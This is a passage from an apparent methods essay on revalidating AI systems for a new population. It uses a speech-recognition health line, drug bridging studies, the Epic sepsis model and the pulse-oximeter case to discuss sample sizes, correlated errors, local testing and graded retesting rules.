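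These estimates depend heavily on agreement between the two recognisers. When Waheed and colleagues left out the second recogniser, the average error in the predicted count rose from about one word per recording to three. *Read What You Hear* (2026) describes a method that instead uses a speech-synthesis model to check the transcript against the sound, so errors that both recognisers tend to make should matter less.

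### When two systems make the same mistake

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two systems are wrong together:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one recogniser gets 10 percent of doses wrong and the other 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5 percent of doses. If the better recogniser never errs without the other, both are wrong on 5 percent. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 2.5 percent, so comparing the two could miss half of the better recogniser's errors. (It would miss somewhat fewer in practice, because two wrong transcripts can differ.)

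Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge whether statements were true. Pairing models from different developers lowered the correlation between the two models, in one set of measurements from 0.36 to 0.26, but did not consistently reduce how often both accepted a false statement. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation, so a less accurate second model can cancel the benefit of using a different developer's model.

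Adding more systems may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

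Running one model repeatedly is no safer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed a test in which models answered each difficult science question 50 times. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate.

These are all tests of language models on text, so researchers would have to measure how strongly speech recognisers' errors are correlated. But two recognisers that both learned from standard speech could easily make the same mistake on a regional vowel, and some developers have trained their recognisers on Whisper's transcripts. The operator can use the screen to decide whose calls to check first, or to stop early if the results are terrible, but she can't use a good result to skip the test.

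### Choosing the callers and fixing the rules

Her test should include calls like those the line will receive in the second region. Suppose she can check 300 calls. If she samples each group in proportion to its share there, she will check 60 calls from first-language callers with a near-standard accent, 90 from first-language callers with a strong local accent and 150 from second-language callers. If the group rates from the first region hold, the standard error of the overall rate will be about 1.6 points. If she copied the first region's mix and reweighted the results to match the second region, only 15 calls would come from second-language callers, and the standard error would be 4.6 points.

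Within each group, the sample should also contain the right share of bad connections. Software can help her find these without a transcript. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) uses a few simple rules to flag a recording if, for example, the speech is faint, the sound is distorted or there are long silences. The flagged clips, 19 percent of the total, had a WER of 7.3 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for the others. If a fifth of the second region's recordings are flagged, about a fifth of the test calls should be too.

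The operator should also record how many callers in each group refuse consent, since refusals, like dropouts, can skew a group towards its more fluent speakers.

Next, people from the region transcribe the calls, because they know the accents, street names and local names of medicines. They could start from the software's output and correct it, as several analysts did over several rounds to make the reference transcripts for *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*. This saves time, but someone who has just read "fifty" may hear "fifty" when the caller mumbles "fifteen". The transcribers should therefore write down the doses, medicines and addresses they hear before they see the software's version.

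Two people should independently transcribe at least some of the calls. The radio researchers found that their software's error rate was only modestly higher than the rate of disagreement between two human transcribers. When the two rates are that close, some of the software's apparent errors may be the transcriber's. If two local transcribers disagree on 3 percent of doses, the test can't reliably show that the software gets fewer than 3 percent wrong.

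The operator's claim is about errors that nobody catches, so the test has to include nurses too. Nurses from the second region receive the software's transcripts, can listen to the recording when something looks odd, and write down the dose and address. A call counts as a failure if what they write differs from what the caller said. The test calls should arrive among the nurses' ordinary work, because nurses who know a transcript may contain a planted or recorded error will probably check it more carefully.

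Whoever runs the test has to write down what counts as a failure before anyone sees the results. The definition must cover whether a misspelt street counts if the ambulance would still find it, and how to count calls that nobody can understand or that the caller abandons. Kaur recommends that testers register the types of harm, the rate they want to be able to detect, the sampling plan and the decision rule in advance. Otherwise they can adjust any of these until the system passes. The operator's rule could be that the software passes if the upper end of the 95 percent interval for its failure rate is below 12 percent.

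The grader, whether a nurse or a language model, also needs checking, as in the refusal tests. A second person should grade a random sample of the calls, including many that the first grader passed. Small grading errors matter most when failures are rare, because wrongly flagged calls can then outnumber the real failures.

### What a clean result means

If the software's true failure rate is p and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

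1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If none of 300 calls fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent. The true rate could still be higher, but a higher rate would produce at least one failure in 300 calls more than 95 percent of the time.

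The bound assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only a share s of them, the chance of recording no failures is (1 − s × p)ⁿ, and the bound rises to 3/(s × n). A grader that misses half the failures raises the bound from 1 to 2 percent.

### Several calls from the same person

Calls from one person resemble each other. If the software misreads someone's accent on one call, it will probably do so on the next, so the operator learns less from ten calls by one caller than from one call by each of ten callers.

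Let m be the number of calls per caller and r the correlation between the results of two calls from the same person. The variance of one caller's number of failures is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is r times the variance of a single call. This variance is therefore 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the calls were independent. Dividing the number of calls by this factor gives the number of independent calls that would be equally informative.

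Suppose 30 people make ten calls each and r is 0.2. The factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 300 calls are equivalent to about 107 independent calls. If none fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 2.8 percent instead of 1 percent.

| Callers | Calls each | Equivalent independent calls | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 150 | 2 | 250 | 1.2% |
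| 60 | 5 | 167 | 1.8% |
| 30 | 10 | 107 | 2.8% |

However many calls the same 30 people made, they could never count as more than 30/0.2, or 150.

The operator has to estimate r, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between callers. In the earlier invented example, the software transcribed one second-language caller in five very badly and the rest fairly well. In that case, r would be 0.43 for whether a message contains a critical error and 0.09 for whether it contains an uncaught one. So 0.2 is only a plausible value, and she should recalculate r from her own results.

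Kaur warns that putting the reduced number of calls into a formula for independent cases is only a rough method. She prefers a model that gives each caller a separate failure rate, such as the beta-binomial. With 30 callers, that model gives a bound of about 1.8 percent, so the rough method's 2.8 percent is on the cautious side. Both bounds are well above 1 percent.

Published results often leave out the information needed for this adjustment. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which counts 4 harmful results among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, but the report does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to harmful results, but not how often users would receive a harmful answer.

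#### A result with failures

Now suppose the software fails on 24 of the 300 calls, or 8 percent. The usual approximate 95 percent interval is

8% ± 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / n)

| | n | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| **300 callers, one call each** | 300 | 4.9 to 11.1% |
| **30 callers, ten calls each** | 107 | 2.9 to 13.1% |

With 300 different callers, the software passes because the whole interval is below 12 percent. The operator also learns that it does worse here than in the first region, whose rate of 3.05 percent is below the interval. With 30 callers, the software doesn't pass, and its rate could be the same as in the first region. The reweighted estimate of 8.9 percent is inside both intervals.

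She can also calculate the interval by resampling. Ding uses this method, a *clustered bootstrap*, for data in which each of 53 people tested many questions. For the health line, a computer would draw at random 30 times from the 30 callers, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then draw at random from each selected caller's calls and calculate the failure rate. It would repeat this 2,000 times, and the interval would span the middle 95 percent of the rates. This method needs no estimate of r, but it can't make up for having few callers. If none of the 30 mixes English with Vietnamese, the resampled data won't include anyone who does.

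Before starting, the operator should calculate whether 300 calls are enough. Software with a true rate of 8.9 percent meets her 12 percent limit, but it will pass a 300-call test only about half the time, because the upper end of the interval must also be below 12 percent. For an 80 percent chance of passing, she needs roughly 660 callers with one call each, or 1,190 calls if each caller makes five.

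### Harms too rare for a sample

Some errors are much rarer and much worse, such as sending an ambulance to the wrong town. If this happened once in 1,000 calls, a test of 300 calls would have a 74 percent chance of including no such errors.

Kaur makes the same calculation for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that testers use to see whether a language model refuses.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts produce none | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5 percent |
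|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

Finding no failures in 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 percent, but hardly any evidence against a rate of 0.1 percent.

Kaur also calculates how far a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a tester thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.5 percent. To update the odds of the higher rate, the tester multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of the observed result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate. If 520 prompts produce no harmful responses, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to about 7 percent. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result has a ratio of 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 44 percent.

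One harmful answer in a test of 520 answers can be reassuring or worrying, depending on the rate testers expected. If they expected 1 percent, they would have predicted about five harmful answers, so seeing only one makes a lower rate more likely. If they expected 0.1 percent, they would have predicted about one harmful answer in every two such tests, so seeing one in a single test makes a higher rate more likely.

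How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose approving a dangerous system is a hundred times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the system is equally likely to be either before testing. Approval then makes sense only once the odds that the system is dangerous fall to 1 to 100. If a dangerous system fails on 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on half that, reaching those odds takes 915 prompts without a failure. If both rates are a tenth as high, it takes 9,204 prompts, and if they are a hundredth as high, 92,097.

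These figures assume that testers draw ordinary cases and wait for a failure. They can learn more from each test by trying to cause failures. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled tester's campaign produces a harmful answer 90 percent of the time if the model is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it is acceptable. A campaign that produces no harmful answer therefore divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Matching this would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1 percent. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, finding nothing reduces the odds by only a third.

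For the health line, such a campaign could use pairs of similar-sounding town and street names from the second region. Local speakers would say them on weak mobile connections, in a hurry, with a television on. The operator should first try the campaign on a recogniser that she knows confuses these names, to see how often it exposes the fault, and on one that handles them acceptably. She should also count the whole campaign as one trial, however many recordings it contains, because the testers choose each recording based on the previous ones. The campaign can show whether the software has a fault that would eventually send an ambulance to the wrong town, but it can't measure how often that would happen, because callers rarely name the streets that are easiest to confuse.

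### Borrowing from the first region

Local calls are expensive, and the operator already has results from the first region. She can give those results less weight than local ones, rather than discarding them or treating them as if they came from the second region.

In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* expresses what someone believes about a rate before seeing the new data. To build one from old data, the operator chooses a weight a between 0 and 1 and counts each old call as a fraction a of a new one. Her estimate is then

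(a × old failures + new failures + 1) / (a × old calls + new calls + 2)

The 1 and the 2 come from treating every possible rate as equally likely before seeing any data at all.

In this invented example, the first region has now checked 400 calls from second-language callers and found 56 failures, or 14 percent. The second region tests one call from each of 100 second-language callers and finds 20 failures.

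| Weight on the old calls | Estimated rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6% | 13.4 to 28.9% |
| 0.25 | 17.3% | 12.4 to 22.8% |
| 1 | 15.3% | 12.3 to 18.6% |

If the two regions are alike, the old calls make the estimate more precise without biasing it. At a weight of 0.25, they add as much information as another 100 local calls. But if noisy phone lines have raised the true rate in the second region to 20 percent, giving the old calls full weight produces an interval that ends at 18.6 percent, below the true rate. If the operator's limit for this group were 20 percent, the software would pass, but only because most of the data came from a region with better phone lines.

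She may not be able to tell from the new data whether the regions differ. If both had the same rate, samples of these sizes would still differ by 6 points or more about one time in seven, so a test for a difference would find nothing significant. Some priors automatically reduce the weight on old results when they conflict with new ones, but this also requires enough new data to detect a conflict. Borrowing is therefore both riskiest and most tempting when the local sample is small.

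The weight should depend on what the operator knows about the two regions. If her diagram marks phone lines, street names and nurses as possible differences, a weight near 1 is hard to defend. She should choose the weight before seeing the results and also report the estimate with a weight of 0. She also has to borrow within each group, because a prior built from the first region's overall rate of 3.05 percent would bring back that region's mix of callers.

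Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, use old knowledge in a way that lets the local data correct it. A program trained elsewhere predicts the result for every local recording, including those nobody has checked, and people check a random sample. The basic estimate is

average prediction for the unchecked calls + average of (true result − prediction) for the checked calls

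Suppose the program predicts an average WER of 12 percent for 5,000 unchecked calls. On 200 checked calls, it predicts 13 percent, but the true WER is 19 percent. The prediction for the checked calls was 6 points too low, so the estimate is 12 + 6, or 18 percent. This correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the program underestimates errors on local accents, though poor predictions can make the estimate less precise.

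Vadlamani and colleagues also use the checked calls to improve the predictions and to decide how much weight, if any, to give them. With a large enough sample, the result should be at least as precise as one from the checked calls alone. In small samples the adjustment can go wrong, and one version of the method did slightly worse than using no predictions on 500 comparisons of chatbots.

The benefit depends on how well the program predicts. For hourly bicycle rentals, 100 checked cases combined with predictions were as useful as several hundred checked cases alone. For the WER on Yoruba-accented English, adding predictions was equivalent to checking 11 to 15 percent more recordings. At that rate, predictions would add the equivalent of 35 to 45 checked calls to the operator's 300.

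## Setting how much revalidation a claim requires

The operator could check 660 calls in the second region, check fewer and borrow from the first region's results, or reweight those results and check no new calls. The right amount of checking depends on how sensitive the software is to a change of callers and how much harm its errors can do. Drug regulators have long made this kind of decision, because a company that has tested a medicine in one part of the world usually wants to sell it elsewhere.

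### How medicines move between regions

Regulators used to make companies repeat much of their testing before approving a medicine from abroad. In 1998 the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on an alternative through ICH, a body in which drug regulators and manufacturers harmonise their rules. Its guideline, *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data*, is based on the premise that a company need not repeat its whole trial programme in the new region, because many medicines work much the same everywhere and needless repetition delays treatment and wastes money.

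The new region's regulator checks whether the original trials meet its own standards. If they do, the only remaining question is whether the results apply to the people there. ICH uses the term "ethnic factor" for anything that could make the results differ there, including genes, age, weight, diet, smoking, language, medical practice and whether people take their tablets as prescribed.

A drug is more likely to be sensitive to these factors if a small change in dose has a large effect, if the body breaks it down with an enzyme that varies genetically, or if patients usually take it with several other medicines. It is less likely to be sensitive if a wide range of doses is safe and the body hardly breaks it down. ICH says that no single property determines how sensitive a drug is, and that choosing which study to run is a matter of judgement.

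The amount of new evidence depends on both the drug and the regions.

| Situation | New evidence |
|---|---|
| Insensitive drug, similar medical practice | Usually none |
| Sensitive drug, but similar populations and good experience with related drugs | Usually none |
| Sensitive drug and different populations, but similar medical practice and a familiar type of drug | A study of a measurable effect in the body, such as blood pressure |
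| Doubts about the dose, different medical practice, or an unfamiliar type of drug | A controlled clinical trial |

Either kind of study in the table can serve as a *bridging study*, a limited study in the new population that shows whether the existing evidence extends to it. One such study is usually enough. If the drug works as it did in the original region, the regulator accepts the existing evidence. If it works equally well at a different dose, the regulator can often still accept the evidence and change the dose. If the study fails to confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company has to run more trials.

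A bridging study can also be large enough to show that a drug works but too small to show that it is safe. ICH says it generally takes about 300 patients to assess serious side effects that occur in around 1 percent of people. The rule of three gives the same number, because if none of 300 patients has a side effect, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about 1 percent. But a study of that size can't measure such a rate precisely. If three of the 300 patients have the side effect, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.2 to 2.9 percent.

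ICH lists two other reasons for a separate safety study. One is that a serious side effect has occurred in the original region, even once. The other is a suspicion that doctors there report side effects differently, a problem similar to having an unreliable grader.

### Where the comparison with software fails

A drug company sells the same molecule for years, so one bridging study can support the drug for as long as it is sold. But the health line's vendor can replace its model overnight, and a test of version 4 may then provide little evidence about the software in use.

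Drug companies can also judge sensitivity from pharmacology, because they can measure how the body breaks down a drug before anyone in the new region has taken it. The operator has no such measurement for a speech recogniser and has to rely on published accuracy gaps between accents, which vary with the speakers, the recordings and the product.

A drug's dose can be adjusted for a new population. The closest equivalent in many AI products is a cut-off, such as the confidence score below which a nurse must listen to the recording of a call. If the software does worse on second-language callers, a stricter cut-off sends more of their calls to the nurse but doesn't improve the transcripts.

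A bridging study for a drug means giving it to people, whereas the operator can run version 4 on recorded calls without putting anyone at risk, which weakens the case for skipping the study. But ICH wrote its guideline for three large regions. If every hospital counts as a new population, thousands of organisations have to test every product they buy, and hospitals have been arguing about this for several years.

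### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Much of the argument concerns a program from Epic, an electronic health records company. The program estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the risk is high. Researchers judge it mainly by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

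Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023), Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies with 922,754 patients and reports an AUC of 0.65.

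That average is a poor guide to results at any one hospital. Almost all the variation between the results (99.7 percent) was due to something other than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results ranging from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest some reasons. One is that the first version used antibiotic prescriptions to predict sepsis. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so its predictions partly reflected the doctors' suspicions, and that depends on how each hospital works.

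Epic's second version of the model, from 2022, lets each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **Score at which the alarm catches 60 percent of cases** | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| **Share of alerted patients who develop sepsis** | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
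| **Sepsis cases left out of the test** | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four systems. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and its evidence about how well the model ranks patients held up. The alarm cut-off did not carry over. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases. Part of the difference arose because each system had adjusted its own copy of the model, but hospitals also use adjusted copies in practice.

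The last row of the table affects what a hospital can claim. Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. If those patients count as missed, the alarm catches about 42 percent of cases at Michigan (60 percent of the 70 percent that were included) and 54 percent at Emory. A hospital that claims the program "catches 60 percent of sepsis cases" therefore has to state which patients that figure covers.

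Differences within a hospital can matter as much as differences between hospitals. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment can affect the reading. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding and colleagues looked at oximeter readings of 92 to 96 percent, an acceptable level. Blood tests showed the true level was below 88 percent for 11.7 percent of these readings from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from white patients. A hospital that checked only the device's average accuracy on its own patients could easily have missed this disparity.

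### Testing everywhere or testing elsewhere

*External validation* means testing a model on data from outside the development set, and many medical journals treat it as the decisive test. Youssef and colleagues want to replace it with *recurring local validation*, in which every hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and at regular intervals afterward.

They argue that researchers usually choose outside data because it is available, not because it resembles the model's intended patients. They also point out that many models rely on details of how a particular hospital works. They would be suspicious if a program that predicts hospital readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because the patients, care and record-keeping are so different.

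They suggest starting with the hospital's past records and then running the model in "silent mode", in which it makes predictions that staff don't see. The hospital compares the predictions with what happened to the patients and adjusts the model if necessary. Silent mode is safe, but it can't show how staff respond to the predictions. On the health line, it would measure critical errors but not how many of them nurses catch.

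Ning, Volovici and colleagues (2023), in *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare*, defend external validation, but they recommend using new data from the population the model is meant for. In practice, this is close to the local test that Youssef and colleagues want. Both groups distrust results from other populations. A poor result may reflect differences in the data, and a good one may be luck.

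Ning and colleagues also show how hard it is to tell whether two populations are similar enough. Their example is a German score that predicts whether a patient's heart will restart after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. In Germany, 44 percent of hearts restarted. In two other European studies, the rates were 44 and 50 percent, but the score's predictions were off for some groups of patients. In another, the rate was 28 percent and the predictions were good. An operator who picked the population with the most similar overall rate would therefore have picked one where some of the predictions were off.

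Testing elsewhere still has advantages over local testing, because it can include far more cases than one hospital sees and people with no stake in the result can run it. In *RAISE*, Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) recommend that radiology departments have both independent tests on varied data and a check at each hospital. They note that combining many small studies can reveal where a model performs poorly. A health line with 50 messages from second-language callers can't learn much about rare errors from its own data, but twenty such lines might if they pooled their data.

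The first sepsis model also gives little reason to abandon external validation, because external validation exposed its weakness. When a hospital's researchers test a product on their own patients, the result is a local validation for that hospital and an external one for other hospitals. A bad result gives those other hospitals a valuable warning, but only if it is published. Youssef and colleagues are still right that a good result elsewhere shouldn't excuse a hospital from testing.

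### Who can afford to test

A local test compares a model's output with correct answers, or labels. Zvuloni, Celi and Behar (2023), in *Generalization in medical AI*, point out that a new hospital usually has plenty of data but no labels. They describe methods that adapt a model using unlabelled data alone. These methods work less well when the new population is very different, and the hospital still needs some labels to find out whether the adaptation helped.

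Local testing has nevertheless become common in the United States. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of hospitals that use predictive models. The table shows the percentage that had tested all or most of their models on their own data.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy, all hospitals** | 63 | 71 |
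| **Accuracy, members of a hospital group** | 66 | 76 |
| **Accuracy, independent hospitals** | 44 | 41 |
| **Bias, all hospitals** | 44 | 57 |
| **Bias, members of a hospital group** | 46 | 62 |
| **Bias, independent hospitals** | 30 | 31 |

The improvement came from hospitals in larger groups, while independent hospitals showed little change. The true figures may be lower, because only half of the hospitals responded and those that test may have been more willing to reply. The survey also didn't cover how many patients a test included or what happened when a model failed.

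Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the 2024 answers but included hospitals whose models run outside the record system. They found that a third of these hospitals did not check most of their models for accuracy, for bias, or after launch. Of that third, 28 percent had already added generative AI to their records.

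Cost is the main objection to testing everywhere. If transcribing and grading one call took an hour of staff time (an invented figure), the 660-call test would occupy one person for about four months. Half of US acute-care hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and few of those could spare anyone for that long. CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, notes that small organisations also have little power to make a vendor do the work.

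Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, ask why thousands of hospitals should each do this work. A hospital doesn't examine every new doctor's competence from scratch, because a state agency has already licensed the doctor. They think that in a rational system an authoritative agency would do much of the testing of AI once, but no such agency exists.

That is a good argument for sharing the work that doesn't depend on the site. One laboratory could measure a speech recogniser's error rates for thirty accents and publish them for every buyer. The second region would still have to measure how well its own nurses catch errors and how the software handles local street names, just as a licensed doctor still has to learn how a new hospital works.

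### What the rules ask for

In the United States, the most specific guidance comes from two private organisations: the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which they published in September 2025, advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a product and whether they will test it on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. It also advises hospitals to find out whether the product has been tested for the populations they serve, and to make sure it has been tuned or tested on local data.

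The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to check tools that influence clinical decisions more often after launch than tools that help with paperwork. They also want vendors to tell hospitals about updates, since these may call for an extra check. But the guidance contains no sample sizes or pass marks, and CHAI (2025) said each organisation can interpret local validation flexibly, so a hospital could test a tool on twenty patients and say it had followed the advice.

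CHAI (2026) published more detailed playbooks in May, and in June Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certificate. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI and does not validate any product. Even if the health line's parent hospital held the certificate, the operator would still have no evidence about version 4 and second-language callers.

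Although the guidance is voluntary, Palmieri and colleagues expect judges to consult it when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care. This could put small hospitals that can't afford to comply in a difficult position, although courts may take their resources into account.

Palmieri and colleagues say that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, concentrates on AI that works without a physician in the loop. They say the agency would need a much larger budget to cover every AI product in health care. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, including how to detect when it drifts.

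The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with the population more directly. Under Article 10, the data that developers use to train and test a high-risk system must take into account, as far as the system's purpose requires, the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet this requirement if developers trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. The presumption covers only the data, so a recogniser trained on thousands of calls from the second region could meet the requirement and still get too many doses wrong.

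### A graded requirement

None of these rules specifies how many calls the operator should check or what result is good enough, so the procedure below proposes both. ICH is the source for the sensitivity judgement and the steps from no study to a full one, Youssef and colleagues for the repeated local tests, and Joint Commission and CHAI for the extra check after an update. The software version of the sensitivity judgement, the sample sizes, the pass marks and the rules for retesting are new to this proposal. Nobody has tried them in practice, and all the limits are invented.

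The operator begins by writing down the five parts of the new claim: version, users, conditions, harm and rate. For example, she might claim that when residents of the second region phone the line, version 4 leads to an uncaught critical error in at most 12 percent of messages with four critical words. Like a drug regulator, she also checks whether the first region's test was sound, because she can't extend the results of an unsound test to the second region.

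#### Judging sensitivity

She then judges how sensitive the software is to a change of population. Each property ICH lists for drugs has a rough counterpart in software.

| A drug is more sensitive if | Software is more sensitive if | Health line |
|---|---|---|
| A small change in dose has a large effect | One small error can change what staff do | Yes, for doses and addresses |
| The enzyme that breaks it down varies genetically | Error rates are known to differ between groups | Yes, between accents |
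| The body has only one way to break it down | Only one person or check can catch an error | Yes, the nurse |
| Patients take it with many other medicines | The result depends on local equipment or names | Yes, phone lines and streets |
| People are likely to misuse it | Staff may rely on it more than the testers assumed | Possibly, on busy nights |

The answer determines how much new evidence she needs.

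| Software | New population | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensitive | Similar | Reweight the old results |
| Not sensitive | Different | Test only the parts that differ |
| Sensitive | Similar | Test only the parts that differ |
| Sensitive | Different | Test the whole system on local calls |

The health line is in the bottom row, so the second region needs a full test. Suppose a third region later joins, with the same mix of callers, the same nurses and similar phone lines. Only the street names differ, so a bridging study with recordings of local addresses might be enough.

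This is stricter than the drug rules, under which a sensitive drug may need no new study if the populations are similar. It is stricter because a test on recorded calls is cheap compared with a drug trial and exposes nobody to harm. The table's weak point is the word "similar", as the cardiac arrest score shows. An operator who isn't sure whether the populations are similar should choose the lower row.

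#### Matching the study to the harm

A more serious harm needs a lower limit and therefore more evidence.

| Harm | Highest acceptable rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelt name in the file | 20% | About 50 calls |
| A wrong dose or address that nobody catches | 12% | About 660 callers |
| An ambulance sent to the wrong town | 0.1% | About 3,000 calls without a failure, or a deliberate attempt to cause one plus a safeguard |

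Fifty calls are enough to estimate a 10 percent error rate to within about 8 percentage points, which is adequate when the only harm is lost time. The 660 callers figure comes from the earlier calculation for the 12 percent limit. Most operators can't check the 3,000 calls needed for the wrong-town error. She can instead use the campaign with similar-sounding place names and have nurses confirm the town with every caller, whatever the transcript says. She would then have to check that nurses do so.

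#### A pass mark for each group

A limit on the overall rate does little to protect small groups. In the vendor's test in the first region, second-language callers left 5 percent of the messages. If the software had failed on every one of them, the overall rate would have been 1.6 + 0.75 + 5, or 7.35 percent, still below the limit of 12 percent. In the second region they make half the calls, so the limit protects them better, but their rate could still reach 20 percent before the overall rate reached 12 percent.

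The operator therefore sets a second limit of 20 percent on each group's rate. If the true rate for second-language callers is 14 percent, she needs about 260 of them for an 80 percent chance of showing that their rate is below this limit. A test of 660 callers, sampled in proportion to the population, includes 330 second-language callers, which is enough. A limit of 15 percent would be fairer to these callers, but she would need about 9,400 of them for the same chance of showing that their rate is below it.

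Smaller groups are harder to test. Callers who mix English and Vietnamese make up a tenth of the total, so the test would include only 66 of them. Even if the software's failure rate among them were exactly 14 percent, the interval would reach 22 percent and the group would fail the test. The operator can recruit about 200 more such callers, or leave the group out of her claim and have a nurse take their calls without the software.

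She can't do this for every group. If five groups each have an 80 percent chance of passing and their results are independent, the chance that all five pass is only 33 percent. She should choose the groups before the test, picking the callers her sensitivity judgement suggests are most at risk. For other groups, she can report the rates without a pass mark and follow up any that look bad.

#### When the software does not pass

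If a result misses the pass mark because the whole interval is above the limit, the software is not good enough. If the limit falls inside the interval, the test was too small to tell, and she can add calls, provided she planned for this in advance. Either way, she may not start using the software and wait for complaints.

If the software is not good enough, she looks for the cause. The language setting may be wrong, or nurses may not be reading doses back. She needs new calls to test the fix, because she used the old ones to find the problem. She also has to cap the number of attempts, because software whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one test by luck, but a 12 percent chance of passing at least one of five.

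She could also buy a different product. Ning and colleagues recommend building a new model for a new population instead of extending an old one, and a score developed on Asian patients eventually outperformed the German cardiac arrest score there. A health line can't build its own recogniser, but it can ask whether another vendor has one trained on similar callers.

#### When to test again

The evidence stays valid only as long as the five parts of the claim stay the same. How much of the validation she has to repeat depends on what changes.

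| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New software version | Run it on the stored test calls and compare it with the old version, group by group |
| Different shares of groups already tested | Reweight the results |
| A new group of callers | Test that group, with about 260 callers |
| A new channel, such as an app | Have the same people call through both channels |
| New nurses or a new routine | Give the nurses transcripts with known errors |
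| No known change | Check a sample of recent calls every quarter |

Testing a new version takes much less work with the stored calls, because they already have correct transcripts. Newer recognisers sometimes do worse on particular accents, so she has to compare the old and new versions for every group. If the new version makes different kinds of errors, she also has to test the nurses again. She should never give the stored calls to the vendor, who could train the next version on them.

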